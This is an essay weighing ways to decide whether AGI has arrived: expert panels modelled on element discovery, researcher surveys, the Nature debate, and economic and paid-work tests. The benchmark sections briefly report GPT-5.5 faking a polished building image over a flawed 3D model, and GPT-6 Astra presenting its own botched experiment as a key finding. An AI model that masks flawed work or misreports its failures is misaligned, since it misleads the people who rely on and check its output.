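The unions had asked for criteria that "must be satisfied", and the group decided it could not write them. In the report on the first phase, *Criteria that must be satisfied for the discovery of a new chemical element*, Wapstra (1991) admits that the title no longer fits the contents. Only one property, an unambiguous X-ray spectrum, could uncontroversially establish a new element by itself. Other properties had to be combined, in ways that would differ from case to case, and a fixed code would have put research in a "strait jacket".

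The group defined discovery as demonstrating, beyond reasonable doubt, the existence of a nucleus with an atomic number (its number of protons) that nobody has identified before. The nucleus must also last at least 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, roughly the time it needs to acquire the outer electrons that give an element its chemistry. The group then listed the kinds of evidence a laboratory might offer and commented on the value of each. A half-life, for example, helps to characterise a sample but rarely reveals its atomic number. Deciding whether the evidence in a given case was good enough still required judgement. Wapstra writes that the "only realistic way" to decide was for informed and neutral physicists and chemists to study the material and consult experts in the field.

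Before judging any disputed claim, the group practised on uncontested ones, including some reports that had later turned out to be wrong. It met in all three laboratories and spent about half its time there with the resident scientists. All three laboratories accepted the criteria before the group applied them.

Element 104 shows how the group weighed evidence. In 1964 the Dubna team bombarded plutonium with neon and detected atoms that split spontaneously, but the group judged this evidence inconclusive. Dubna's stronger evidence, from 1969 and 1970, was chemical. The periodic table places element 104 below titanium, zirconium and hafnium, so its chloride should evaporate more easily than those of the elements just before it. The researchers turned the new atoms into chloride within a fraction of a second and sent them down a four-metre quartz tube. Some came through and then split. They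 had to be element 104, because the reaction could make nothing heavier, and no lighter element that splits spontaneously has such a volatile chloride. At about the same time, Berkeley identified the element by following its decay into known forms of element 102. The group divided the credit between Dubna and Berkeley.

Nobody had asked these nine scientists to choose names, and the dispute over names continued without them. IUPAC's nomenclature committee proposed a set of names in 1994, but Americans and Germans objected, and scientists in different countries kept using rival names. IUPAC adopted a compromise in 1997.

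| Element | Credit, according to the group | Name proposed in 1994 | Name since 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | Dubna and Berkeley | Dubnium | Rutherfordium |
| 105 | Dubna and Berkeley | Joliotium | Dubnium |
| 106 | Berkeley and Livermore | Rutherfordium | Seaborgium |
| 107 | Darmstadt | Bohrium | Bohrium |
| 108 | Darmstadt, with weaker evidence from Dubna | Hahnium | Hassium |
| 109 | Darmstadt | Meitnerium | Meitnerium |

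Not everyone accepted the verdicts. All three laboratories published responses, the longest from Berkeley, and Greenwood says only that the scientific community widely accepted the conclusions. But later panels judged new claims against the same criteria, and the unions then recognised elements 113, 115, 117 and 118, which completed the seventh row of the periodic table, as IUPAC's *Discovery and Assignment of Elements* announced. The unions kept the criteria until they revised them in IUPAC/IUPAP's *On the discovery of new elements* (2020), after five months of open comment.

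### How much of this carries over to AGI

The element panels combined agreed criteria with expert judgement. The criteria let laboratories know in advance what sort of evidence would count and made it harder for judges to favour a friend. The judges assessed combinations of evidence that the criteria did not cover. A panel on AGI could work the same way, with something like Google DeepMind's ten-faculty profile as its evidence and published guidance on how to interpret it.

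A panel on general intelligence would lack the element panels' greatest advantage. Physicists have known since 1913 that the number of protons in the nucleus distinguishes one element from another, so a sample either contained atoms with 104 protons or did not. No one has found an equivalent for general intelligence, which may only mean that the field is young. When Lavoisier listed the elements in the late eighteenth century, he defined them as substances that chemistry could not break down. His list therefore included some compounds that chemists had not yet managed to separate, and a panel of the best chemists of 1790 would have endorsed some of these mistakes.

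The 1987 group had to settle a few questions that no experiment could answer. One was who discovered an element when one paper contained signs of it but no proof, and a second paper supplied the missing proof but was not sufficient by itself. In such cases the group named no winner and instead wrote a "discovery profile", which traced how conviction had built up and which steps mattered most. For lawrencium, element 103, conviction built up over a decade of work in two laboratories. There may likewise be no single date on which AGI was first achieved, and a profile of this kind would be a more truthful answer to the question of which model came first.

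Expert panels can also be too slow for AI. Greenwood's group worked for five years, and its members spent some thousands of hours on the task, but element 104 did not change in that time. An AI panel that took so long would deliver its verdict on a system nobody used any more, so it would probably have to be a standing body with its criteria and tests ready before each release.

### What researchers have said in surveys

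A survey is quicker than a panel. The most quoted one in this debate is part of a study of the future of AI research that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research laboratory. TechSpot reported that 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

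That result is a forecast about a method, so a respondent could have expected AGI within two years and still ticked "unlikely", believing it needed one more good idea. The 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% took the questions about AI with a body, and slightly over 55% took those about reasoning.

In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) report a survey closer to the present dispute. Between November 2024 and January 2025, they asked 303 researchers, mostly academics, whether current systems based on large language models were intelligent, and about 29% agreed. The researchers also marked which animals and machines on a list were intelligent, and the share who marked language models fell between the shares for ants and amoebas.

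The respondents largely agreed on what intelligence requires. More than 80% chose generalisation, adaptability and reasoning, and the choice of criteria hardly varied with field or seniority. But they disagreed about whether the systems were intelligent. Some 56% of students said they were, against 48% of postdocs and only about 23% of senior researchers. Around 45% of cognitive scientists said yes, but only 14% of computational linguists did. Experts who share criteria can therefore disagree about whether the same systems meet them, so an agreed definition may not end the argument. Supporters of expert consensus would also have to say which of these groups to believe.

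Answers to such questions are also noisy. About 47% of the respondents did not mark embodiment as something current language models lack, although ChatGPT has no body. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it, and many of them stopped when the questions about intelligence began.

Small changes in a survey's wording can have very large effects on experts' answers. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, but they were 69 years apart. A survey on whether AGI has arrived, rather than when it will, would have the same problem, because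 a respondent's answer might depend on whether the question mentioned tasks, jobs or minds.

All three surveys closed before anyone had used the models behind the claims of September 2026, so they don't measure what experts think of those models. But they show that as recently as January 2025, most researchers would have rejected such a claim.

### The argument in *Nature*

Experts also give their views in writing. In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas of Google and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared that AGI had arrived. Agüera y Arcas still defends the claim. He told Musser that a model has to acquire grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world to predict the next word well, so learning language brings general ability with it. In people, language and reasoning can be separate, since some patients who lose their language to brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.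 Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, he wrote that a growing number of ordinary people seemed to agree with him, while the "experts" (his quotation marks) were more divided.

The February 2026 comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks is the most prominent attempt to persuade experts. The four come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. They begin by arguing that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability, because no individual person would meet those conditions either.

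They then sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes for the University of California:

- Turing-test level, which requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level, which requires gold-medal results at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- Superhuman level, which requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

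According to the four, leading models had reached the first two levels. They see no reason to demand the third of a machine, since hardly any human reaches it. They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

Their strongest argument is that we should judge language models by the same standard as people. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and often on much weaker evidence than language models supply. Most of the replies are objections to this step.

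Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus answer that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In one experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among new pictures, but nobody credits the pigeons with abstract reasoning. The three also cite a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The final ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident answers even when the input flagged the uncertainty. This difference matters in practice because a system that doesn't detect when it is guessing will fail in places its test scores don't predict.

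The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, used an older argument that a gigantic table listing a good reply to every possible message could in principle hold any conversation, yet no one would call the table intelligent. So it is reasonable to consider how a system came to produce its answers. A shopper can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but not in a town where many people make convincing fake fruit. The analogy shows that a machine's behaviour is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same behaviour in a person, but not how much better the machine must perform to make up the difference. Maudlin himself holds that no output could ever suffice by itself.

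*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), another reply in *Nature*, goes further. Engineers know that a language model's output comes from statistical optimisation of next-word prediction, and Vannacci thinks this explains the behaviour without any need to mention intelligence. He would accept AGI only if the known mechanism could not fully account for what a system does. It is hard to see how anything people build could pass this test, since its behaviour will always follow from its mechanism. Human behaviour may follow from the mechanism of the brain in the same way. If neuroscientists one day explained every word a person says in terms of nerve cells, few of us would conclude that the person had never been intelligent.

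Other critics objected to the definition. The four start from the common idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and later dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. Daniel Story, also writing at Daily Nous, found this puzzling because their own definition uses humans as the standard. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the four switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing.

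The main dispute is whether good enough behaviour is sufficient for intelligence or the process behind it also matters. Philosophers have disagreed about this since long before language models existed, and better models alone won't resolve it. However, Marcus and his co-authors expect systems with the wrong kind of process to break down under unfamiliar conditions, which can be observed. If the breakdowns stopped, they would have less reason to resist, but Maudlin's objection would be unaffected.

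### When agreement is evidence

If most experts did come to agree, outsiders would want to know how far to trust them. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when a group's majority vote is more reliable than its individual members. If eleven experts each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, their majority will be right about 92% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the vote will be unanimous but right only 70% of the time. If they judge independently but each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 25% of the time.

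Agreement among AI researchers is probably weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they read the same benchmark results and try the same few models, so they will tend to make the same mistakes. Four people from different disciplines wrote the *Nature* article, but they reached their conclusion after a year of talking to one another. Those discussions may well have improved their argument, but we should not count their agreement as four independent judgments. Condorcet's calculation also assumes that the question has a right answer. It applies to whether a model can learn a new job from a week of instruction, but much less clearly to what "AGI" should mean.

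People can also agree to the same sentence and mean different things by it. *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, a philosophical paper, describes how the biochemist Peter Mitchell drew up a table to show that his field was coming to accept his theory of how cells produce energy. He listed some colleagues as partly convinced of the theory, when in fact they were convinced that only part of it was right. The version everybody agreed on had so little content that the theory's declared opponents could accept it. People could easily agree that "AGI has arrived" in the same way, while meaning different things by it.

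The same paper distinguishes agreement among specialists from the agreement they present to the public. The US National Institutes of Health used to hold conferences at which a panel heard the evidence on a disputed treatment and issued a statement. The philosopher Miriam Solomon argued that researchers had usually reached agreement before the conference began, and that the conference mainly served to publicize it with some authority, though she examined only two of more than 157 conferences in detail. An American conference in 1977 and a Danish one in 1983 also came to different conclusions about breast cancer screening, perhaps because they were advising different publics. If Solomon is right, a panel on AGI would be good at announcing a consensus that researchers had already reached, but poor at creating one.

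### Who would sit on the panel

The choice of experts nearly determines the answer. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by whether machines outperform people at most paid work, which economists know more about than computer scientists do. A definition based on human cognition calls for psychologists. One of them, Alison Gopnik, told Scientific American that AGI was little more than "a very good marketing slogan", so she might refuse to give a verdict. Linguists would also have a case for inclusion if Agüera y Arcas is right about language, and computational linguists were among the most sceptical respondents in Højer's survey. A mixed panel would avoid leaving the decision to a single discipline, but its members would first have to settle the argument over definitions, as the element group did.

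The other difficulty is that experts may have a stake in the answer. People who work for an AI company may own shares in it, and they are unlikely to want to contradict their president in public. Højer and colleagues found that respondents whose goal was to create intelligent systems were more likely to call existing ones intelligent. This does not prove bias, because people who think machines can be intelligent are more likely to try to build them. Sceptics have interests too, since someone who has spent ten years calling language models a dead end has a reputation to protect.

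Excluding everybody with a stake would leave out the people who know most about how the newest systems work. The element group solved this by keeping the laboratories' scientists off the panel but questioning them at length. An AGI panel could do the same with company engineers, provided the companies gave it real access to their models. The medical conferences went further and barred members with a career interest in the topic as well as those with a financial one. When nobody is free of such interests, panels usually disclose them instead, so that readers can discount an opinion, though they won't know by how much.

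Published reasons help more than either rule because readers can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it. The element group explained its reasoning claim by claim, and the same journal published the laboratories' objections and the group's reply. A vote alone, such as the one astronomers took in 2006 on the definition of a planet, gives outsiders much less to examine.

Even a well-chosen panel might not agree, and its members might be right not to. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, describe two friends who divide a restaurant bill and get $43 and $45 a head. Each should become less confident, since one of them has made a mistake and neither can tell which. The case is different for two research teams with rival explanations of a rare disease, because more evidence is coming. If both teams compromised now, the field might settle too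 early on a false explanation. The dispute over AGI is more like the disagreement between the research teams, because new models and new tests arrive every few months.

Some people need an answer before the field agrees on one. OpenAI and Microsoft, for instance, agreed in 2025 that an expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. For such cases, the philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore suggest a weaker kind of consensus, in which members who still disagree accept that they were heard fairly and let a position stand as the group's. They would also have the panel publish the minority's view, because a verdict is more convincing when readers can see the best case against it.

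## The case for practical consequences

Some people expect AI systems' effects on work, science and the economy to settle whether they are AGI. If the systems did most of the work that people now do for pay, few of us would care whether they deserved the name. A critic who still refused to use it would expect the same things of the systems as everybody else. If instead a company announced AGI and ten years later people held the same jobs, incomes grew at the old rate and laboratories made discoveries no faster, nobody would have learned anything from the announcement. The blog post *Beyond the Turing Test* says the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job", rather than whether it can think.

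### James and the squirrel

This view is rooted in pragmatism, the philosophy that ties the meaning of an idea to its practical effects. William James (1907), in *What Pragmatism Means*, describes a camping party arguing about a squirrel. The squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man on the far side walks round the tree to see it. The squirrel moves just as fast, keeping the trunk between them. The man certainly goes round the tree, but the campers were evenly split over whether he goes round the squirrel, and they wanted James to break the tie.

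James answered that it depends on what the campers mean in practice by "going round". If they mean being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round it. If they mean being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left, he doesn't, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. Most of the campers thought this settled the dispute, though one or two complained that they had meant plain English "round".

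William James's method for settling a dispute that seems endless was to ask what practical difference it would make to anyone if one side were right. If it would make none, the two views mean the same thing and the dispute is idle. Two people might agree on which jobs GPT-6 Astra can do, how often it fails and how it will affect wages, and still disagree about whether it is AGI. James would consider their dispute idle.

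James's method works only if people can foresee the practical differences, and one of his own examples shows how they can miss them. Chemists had long argued over whether certain compounds had a hydrogen atom that moved about inside the molecule or were unstable mixtures of two substances. Wilhelm Ostwald held that no experimental result could depend on which view was right, and compared the quarrel to one over whether a brownie or an elf makes dough rise. In 1911, four years after James published the example, Ludwig Knorr cooled one of these compounds to about −78°C and separated two forms of it, which showed that the idea of a mixture had consequences an experiment could detect. A dispute over AGI that looks idle today could likewise concern a real difference that nobody has yet found a way to observe, such as how systems cope with conditions unlike any in their training.

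### Evidence of AGI, or an end to the argument

William James described an argument over whether a man circling a tree also goes round a squirrel that keeps to the far side of the trunk. He ended it without deciding who was right. People who would settle disputes about AGI by practical consequences sometimes want only to end the argument in this way, and sometimes want the consequences to show who was right.

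One claim is that practical effects are evidence of AGI. Doing the work of a lawyer, an engineer and a bookkeeper takes broad ability, so a system that does all three jobs probably has it. This argument works only if "AGI" already means something other than having these effects. The inference can also be wrong, because a system could have the effects without being AGI, just as a patient can recover for reasons unrelated to a drug.

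A separate claim is that large enough practical effects will end the argument, however AGI is defined. This is a prediction about what people will accept. Cyclists accepted the air tyre once it won races, and the public could similarly come to accept that AGI has been achieved. People could accept or reject that claim regardless of whether the systems had general intelligence.

James goes on in the lecture to make a bolder claim, that an idea is true so far as it works. On that view, the statement that a system is AGI could become true because the label proved useful, and claiming that the system is AGI would no longer differ from claiming that the label is useful. Readers can use James's method without accepting this theory of truth, and he presents the two as separate.

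### The proposed tests

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes. The test would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that AI programs could do acceptably. His sample of jobs, from an American listing service, included geographer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult, and replied that humans do all of those jobs.

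Nilsson later softened the test, as noted in *What is AGI?* (2013) by MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI. Machines would only need to be able to automate the jobs, partly because many of the jobs would disappear, as the manufacture of buggy whips did. MIRI suggested a vocational exam for each job, like the written and driving tests for truck drivers. In this form the test no longer depends on consequences, because a system could pass every exam without ever doing paid work.

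Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, would judge AGI by economic growth. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him in 2025 what Microsoft would do with so much machine intelligence, he said growth was the first thing to look for (*Satya Nadella*). He dismissed companies' own AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". His benchmark was a world economy growing at 10% a year, with rich countries growing at 5% after inflation.

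Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, preferred to test one system at a time. In his "modern Turing test", according to Fortune (2023), an AI receives $100,000 and must turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, planning an online business, finding manufacturers and listing the item for sale. He offered the test as a measure of "artificial capable intelligence". The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reports that he expected AI to create and sell products on its own within two years.

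One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) describes a less demanding test. Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter, told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives about park and water projects before they go out to bid. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to write the first issues. The work is impressive, but Mollick published his account before customers had a chance to buy, so it doesn't show whether the business can make money. He judged the model "almost" AGI, by a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer.

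Profit is also a noisy measure of ability. If a thousand copies of a mediocre system each opened a risky shop, a few might reach $1 million by luck, while most intelligent people given the same seed money would not. (A reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft used profit too, with a threshold of $100 billion.)

The most ambitious threshold is "transformative AI", which Karnofsky (2016) defined for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The term means AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or greater than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. According to LessWrong, AGI refers to what a system can do, and transformative AI to its effects on the world, so a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

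Nobody has quantified the comparison. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would mean, and Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, admits that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it. Nadella took the phrase to imply very fast growth. But economic historians estimate that Britain's economy grew by less than 2% a year for most of the period from 1760 to 1830, so the industrial revolution would have met neither of his thresholds. It transformed the world because growth continued for generations. If AI produced similarly slow but sustained growth, it could meet Karnofsky's definition without meeting Nadella's thresholds.

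### How well AI systems do paid work

Researchers can test AI on paid work without waiting for the whole economy to change, and OpenAI built GDPval to do this. According to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025), it contains around 1,300 tasks from 44 occupations, in nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US output. In one task, described by Epoch AI, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. Expert graders compared AI models' work with human work, and in September 2025 the best models were already close to matching it.

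That result concerns tasks that somebody had already defined and supplied with files. OpenAI cautioned that most jobs are more than a collection of tasks that can be written down, and said AI would leave people more time for creative work. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* replied that junior lawyers and scientists learn their professions by doing the routine tasks. If so, AI could disrupt a profession without being able to do any of its jobs from start to finish.

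Models do much worse when the whole product has to satisfy a client. The Remote Labor Index uses 240 real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, worth about $600 each. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects when the index began. Less than eight months later, in mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 met it on 16.1%, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

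The Remote Labor Index also shows why people still have to judge the work. On an architecture project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, while its 3D model remained flawed. An evaluator had to open the 3D model in the right software to notice the flaws. AI judges gave GPT-5.5 a score almost three times too high.

Long projects with scattered information are harder still. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes 91 tasks that require models to work through thousands of emails, chat threads, transcripts and data files. Fable 5 did best but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

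Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another, with 100% meaning Epoch could hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. When Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it gave them so little room to respond that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

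Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the employee standard. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

A score of 65% does not mean that AI can do 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those products if an employee had submitted it, so somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. They suggest this as a reason why AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark successes. The impact could therefore rise quickly once models get the last third right. Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.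 Dropping tasks that AI has mastered is a reasonable way to keep the test difficult, but it means the test will tend to show AI failing at the tasks that remain.

Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) looked for sudden jumps across a much wider range of work. They took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's classification of jobs and collected over 17,000 evaluations from workers in those jobs. AI performance was high and improving quickly and broadly, with little sign of abrupt surges in a few tasks. If progress continues like this, the share of work that AI can do will rise steadily, and AGI may not visibly arrive in any particular month.

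### What 10% growth would take

Nadella's thresholds are far above normal growth. The usual figure for growth in the developed world is about 2% a year after inflation. Nadella also put it at about 2% in his 2025 interview, but wrongly suggested that inflation reduced this to zero. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, compared with 14 years at 5% and about seven at 10%.

Economic growth comes from working more hours or from producing more in each hour. American output per hour has risen by about 2% a year on average since the Second World War. If hours worked grew by half a percent a year, 10% growth would require output per hour to rise by about 9.5% a year, almost five times the usual rate. Patel calculated that 10% growth in a world economy of roughly $100 trillion would add $10 trillion in a year.

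Even a very capable system might not achieve this. In an economy where work at a computer uses 40% of labour and equipment, one AI system could learn to do all of that work at almost no cost. If the people and equipment this freed moved into the other 60% and were just as productive there, total output would rise by two thirds. How fast the economy grows depends on how long the change takes. The table adds the effect of the change to ordinary growth of 2% a year.

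| Years the change takes | Growth per year during the change |
|---|---|
| 5 | 13.0% |
| 10 | 7.3% |
| 20 | 4.6% |
| 40 | 3.3% |

A growth threshold measures how quickly businesses adopt a system as much as what the system can do. The same system passes the 10% test if businesses adopt it within five years and fails if they take ten. If they take twenty, growth does not reach even the 5% that Nadella set for rich countries. Actual growth would probably be lower, because people cannot change occupation so easily. It could be higher if the system also sped up research, since new inventions would keep growth going after the reorganisation was complete.

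### Late effects and other causes

Important technologies have spread slowly before. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half around 1920, and the large gains in productivity came in the following decade. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the design of factories, which had been built around a single steam engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with a big electric motor gained little. The benefits came when they gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines, and eventually the whole building, in the order the work required.

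In 1900, a sceptic could have used the productivity figures to argue that electricity was overrated. Software spreads faster than electric motors because nobody has to rebuild a factory to install it, but companies still have to reorganise. Nadella told Patel that the main difficulty with AI would be changing how people work. He compared it to the change when large companies stopped preparing forecasts with faxes and memos and started using computers, email and spreadsheets.

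Defenders can accept the delay and treat large effects as strong evidence for a claim of AGI, but a few years without them as only weak evidence against it. That is reasonable if they also say how long they will wait, because otherwise no economic figures could ever count against them.

The opposite danger is to credit AI with growth that has other causes. The US economy grew by about 6% in 2021 as it recovered from the pandemic, enough to pass Nadella's test for a rich country. China averaged about 10% a year for three decades from 1980, mostly by moving farm workers into industry and investing heavily. Building data centres also adds to output, whether or not the systems inside them prove useful. Nadella allowed for this when he said the growth "can't just be supply-side".

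Economists can reduce the problem by comparing firms and occupations instead of relying on the national total. If AI is the cause, output per hour should rise after adoption, and it should rise most in the firms and occupations that use AI most. These comparisons are still difficult because well-run firms tend to adopt new technology early and would probably have grown faster anyway.

### Narrow inventions and idle machines

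Even growth that undoubtedly came from AI might not come from general intelligence. The steam engine, artificial fertiliser and the shipping container all changed the world economy without being intelligent. A collection of narrow AI systems, each built for one task such as designing drugs or driving trucks, could have effects just as large.

One answer is to look at the breadth of the effects as well as their size. Nilsson's list is useful here because it is so varied. A single system that worked as a paralegal, a geographer and a marriage counsellor would be hard to dismiss as narrow. But counting the jobs a machine takes over can mislead. The computer scientist Ernest Davis notes that a new technology often transforms the whole process instead of doing what people did. Shipping containers eliminated most dock work without performing the dockworkers' tasks. An AI system might similarly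 make an occupation unnecessary without being able to do the job.

This objection weakens only the claim that effects are evidence of AGI. If a collection of narrow systems transformed the economy, people might well call the result AGI or lose interest in the term, and either would end the dispute.

A general system might also have no effects because nobody is allowed to use it or nobody can afford to. During the test of Claude Fable 5 on freelance projects, the US government restricted access to the model when evaluators had scored only 218 of the 240 projects. The restriction did not make the model less capable, but clients could not have used it. Similarly, a system that cost $10,000 an hour could match human ability in everything and still leave the economy almost unchanged. Price matters less at present, since Fable 5 cost a little over $31 per task on the 91 long office tasks, which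 is very little compared with the cost of a professional's time.

Nilsson's softened test avoids this difficulty because it requires only that machines be able to do the jobs. But someone must then choose the jobs, write the exams and set the pass marks. The test therefore loses the main advantage of judging by consequences, which is that nobody has to agree on an exam.

### Whether the verdict comes too late

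Economic effects are visible only after they have happened, and official figures appear later still. A government that waited for 10% growth before calling a system AGI would not learn that it needed a plan for mass unemployment until the unemployment had already begun. It would also be late in introducing safety rules, which are most useful before a powerful system is widely used.

Supporters can reply that tests on paid work give earlier warning. The pass rate on freelance projects rose more than sixfold in less than eight months, though the best agents still failed most of them. A government could use that trend to prepare for the effects on freelancers without deciding whether any agent was AGI. But it would be relying on a forecast, and people who disagree about AGI tend to disagree about forecasts too.

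They can also reply that some questions can wait. Historians will lose little by waiting until 2050 to decide when AGI arrived, and they will have better evidence by then. But by James's own standard, a verdict that comes too late to change what anybody does has very little meaning.

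## The case that no verdict is needed

Many people doubt that anyone needs to know whether a system is AGI. Some expect the argument to fade as people get used to the machines. Others want to drop the term now because they think it misleads researchers and governments.

### How people talk about machines

Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" and abandoned it within a paragraph. To answer it, he would have had to define "machine" and "think". If he defined them by ordinary usage, the answer would come from something like a Gallup poll, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with what is now called the Turing test.

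Later in the 1950 paper, Turing called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He did not say how much would come from a change in educated opinion, which might happen because people had learned something about machines, and how much from a change in the use of words, which can happen without anybody learning anything.

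The change Turing expected had not happened by the end of the century. Chatbots now display the word "thinking" while they work, and few users object. But people casually say many things they would not defend if asked, and most of the researchers in Højer's survey did not call current language models intelligent.

AI Magazine's *The Future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that most people shown today's ChatGPT some years ago would have called it AGI "for sure". If he is right, familiarity may even have made people more reluctant to use the term as the machines have improved. Altman thought the year someone declares AGI mattered far less than the rate of progress, though OpenAI's president declared it the following year.

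The linguist Noam Chomsky regards whether machines think as a matter of decision. English speakers extended the verb "fly" to aeroplanes without first researching whether an aeroplane really does what a bird does. On Chomsky's view, they can choose whether to extend "think" to computers in the same way, and we would learn nothing new about computers or minds from either choice. Some people who have tried to fix a word's meaning later wished they had left it alone, as the astronomer Owen Gingerich did after helping to define "planet".

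Facts can still affect such a decision. In the eighteenth century, audiences watched a chess-playing machine called the Mechanical Turk, which had a human player hidden inside. Anyone who said the machine was thinking would presumably have stopped on learning about the hidden player. So Chomsky may be right that the last step is a choice, but people will want to know how the machine works before they choose.

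### Reasons to drop the milestone

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that a system might meet some definition of AGI, but deny that anything important would follow. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a real milestone, because nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded and the effects on world politics were immediate. They expect AGI to have neither an unmistakable arrival nor immediate effects of that kind.

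They wrote after the 2025 release of OpenAI's o3, which some commentators called AGI. They imagine a much better system of the same design that can find any web page it needs and run any code it finds. If asked to play chess, it would download a chess engine and beat any human. It would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI. Yet it could not learn new skills from experience without further training, and it would probably fail badly at many real tasks.

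Narayanan and Kapoor think that every style of definition has a fatal flaw. Some definitions refer to a system's effects, but those also depend on the rest of the world. However capable an AI system is, it cannot replace a medical researcher if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply because nobody can directly observe whether a system understands or reasons. If a definition relies on benchmarks, developers will build systems that beat the benchmarks without being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can only sensibly call a system AGI in retrospect, and that a company's declaration on release day gives businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently.

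They make a similar argument about danger. Capability is a property of the system, but people decide how much power to give it, for instance by letting it order materials or direct experiments. They therefore reject the idea that humans will lose control when capability reaches some critical level.

Much of this case depends on Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did. Change could be sudden instead if AI systems began to speed up AI research and the better systems that resulted sped it up further. They admit that their forecast could be wrong and recommend early warning systems for such a process. But they point out that it could begin before anyone built AGI, or still not have begun long afterwards. A government worried about runaway AI research should therefore monitor that research, and labelling a system "AGI" would not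 help it much.

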